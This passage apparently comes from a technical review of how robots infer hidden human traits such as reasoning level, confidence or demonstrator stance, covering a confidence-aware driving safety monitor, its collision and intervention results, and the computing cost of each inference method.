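If the option applied to whole routes, it would not have changed the accuracy scores in Milli and Dragan's test, because it adds the same amount to every reward function's probability and the most probable one stays the same. The option would help a robot that can ask a question or wait when it is unsure. A version that judged each step separately could also change the robot's best guess, because it could discount two careless steps and still learn from the third.

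Nobody appears to have tried this for a demonstrator's stance (teaching or simply acting). The closest system is the safety monitor in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), which takes control of a car when a collision could become unavoidable. The monitor infers whether the other driver is leading or following, together with a level of confidence in the whole driver model. It ignores movements that are very unlikely under the model, but when confidence is low, it guards against every movement the other car could make.

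With simulated drivers who followed the model at a roundabout, the monitor intervened about a fifth as often as one that always assumed the worst case. With distracted drivers who held their controls constant, it intervened almost as often as the worst-case monitor and had no collisions. A version that inferred the role but not its confidence collided in 25% of interactions with distracted drivers, whose behavior neither of the two available roles described.

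This system learned its human reward function beforehand, so its results do not show whether a similar option would improve reward inference. A learner that infers whether the demonstrator is teaching could also repeat the laptop error. If a teacher signals in a way that neither model describes, but the route happens to suit someone simply acting on a different reward, the learner would confidently infer the wrong reward instead of choosing "neither".

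### The computing cost of another hidden value

The traits in these systems differ greatly in how much extra computing they need.

| Hidden value | Main extra computation | How the researchers limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning level | A policy for every driver at every level, recomputed whenever the reward weights change | A coarse grid of states |
| Beliefs about others' objectives | An equilibrium for every driver at each step of the search | Parallel computation and at most 40 steps per update in the lane-change test |
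| Relevance of a push | A small optimization for each feature | Estimating relevance before the objective |
| Confidence in a demonstration | Another set of probabilities for each value of β | A fixed list of values, computed after the demonstration |
| Driver's role and confidence | Two games at each moment, one for each role | Three confidence values and precomputed safety limits |

The driving algorithm needs little computation to update its belief about a driver's reasoning level, with one multiplication per level for each action. Most of the computation goes into predicting what a driver at each level would do. Even the coarse grid for two cars has 50 × 4 × 50 × 5 × 5 = 250,000 states, and the algorithm must solve the levels in order because each depends on the one below. Tian and colleagues (2020) considered an exact search over rewards and levels together infeasible, so they averaged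 over the levels. They stopped at level 2, citing psychological evidence that most people reason no further.

Stopping at a low level of reasoning still takes less computation than solving for an equilibrium among all drivers. *ReWAM* (2026), a system for autonomous driving, uses a finite level-k game because finding a joint equilibrium would be too slow for real-time use.

The robot arm had to respond while a person was pushing it, so it could not maintain a joint belief over relevance and every possible objective. Bobu and colleagues therefore split the calculation, so that the amount of computation grew only in proportion to the number of features and the robot could process the features in parallel. This method required the researchers to collect labeled pushes in advance.

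For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues sampled 1,500 alternative paths to estimate how unusual the person's path was. The robot can reuse these paths for every value of the confidence parameter β, because β only rescales costs it has already computed, whereas each new reasoning level requires a new plan.

Inferring whether a demonstrator is teaching or simply acting is closer, in the computation it requires, to inferring a driver's reasoning level than to inferring a correction's relevance, because the learner must plan the teacher's actions around the changing beliefs of a simulated literal learner. Adding a "neither" option that assumes random choices would then take almost no extra computation, because random behavior requires no planning.
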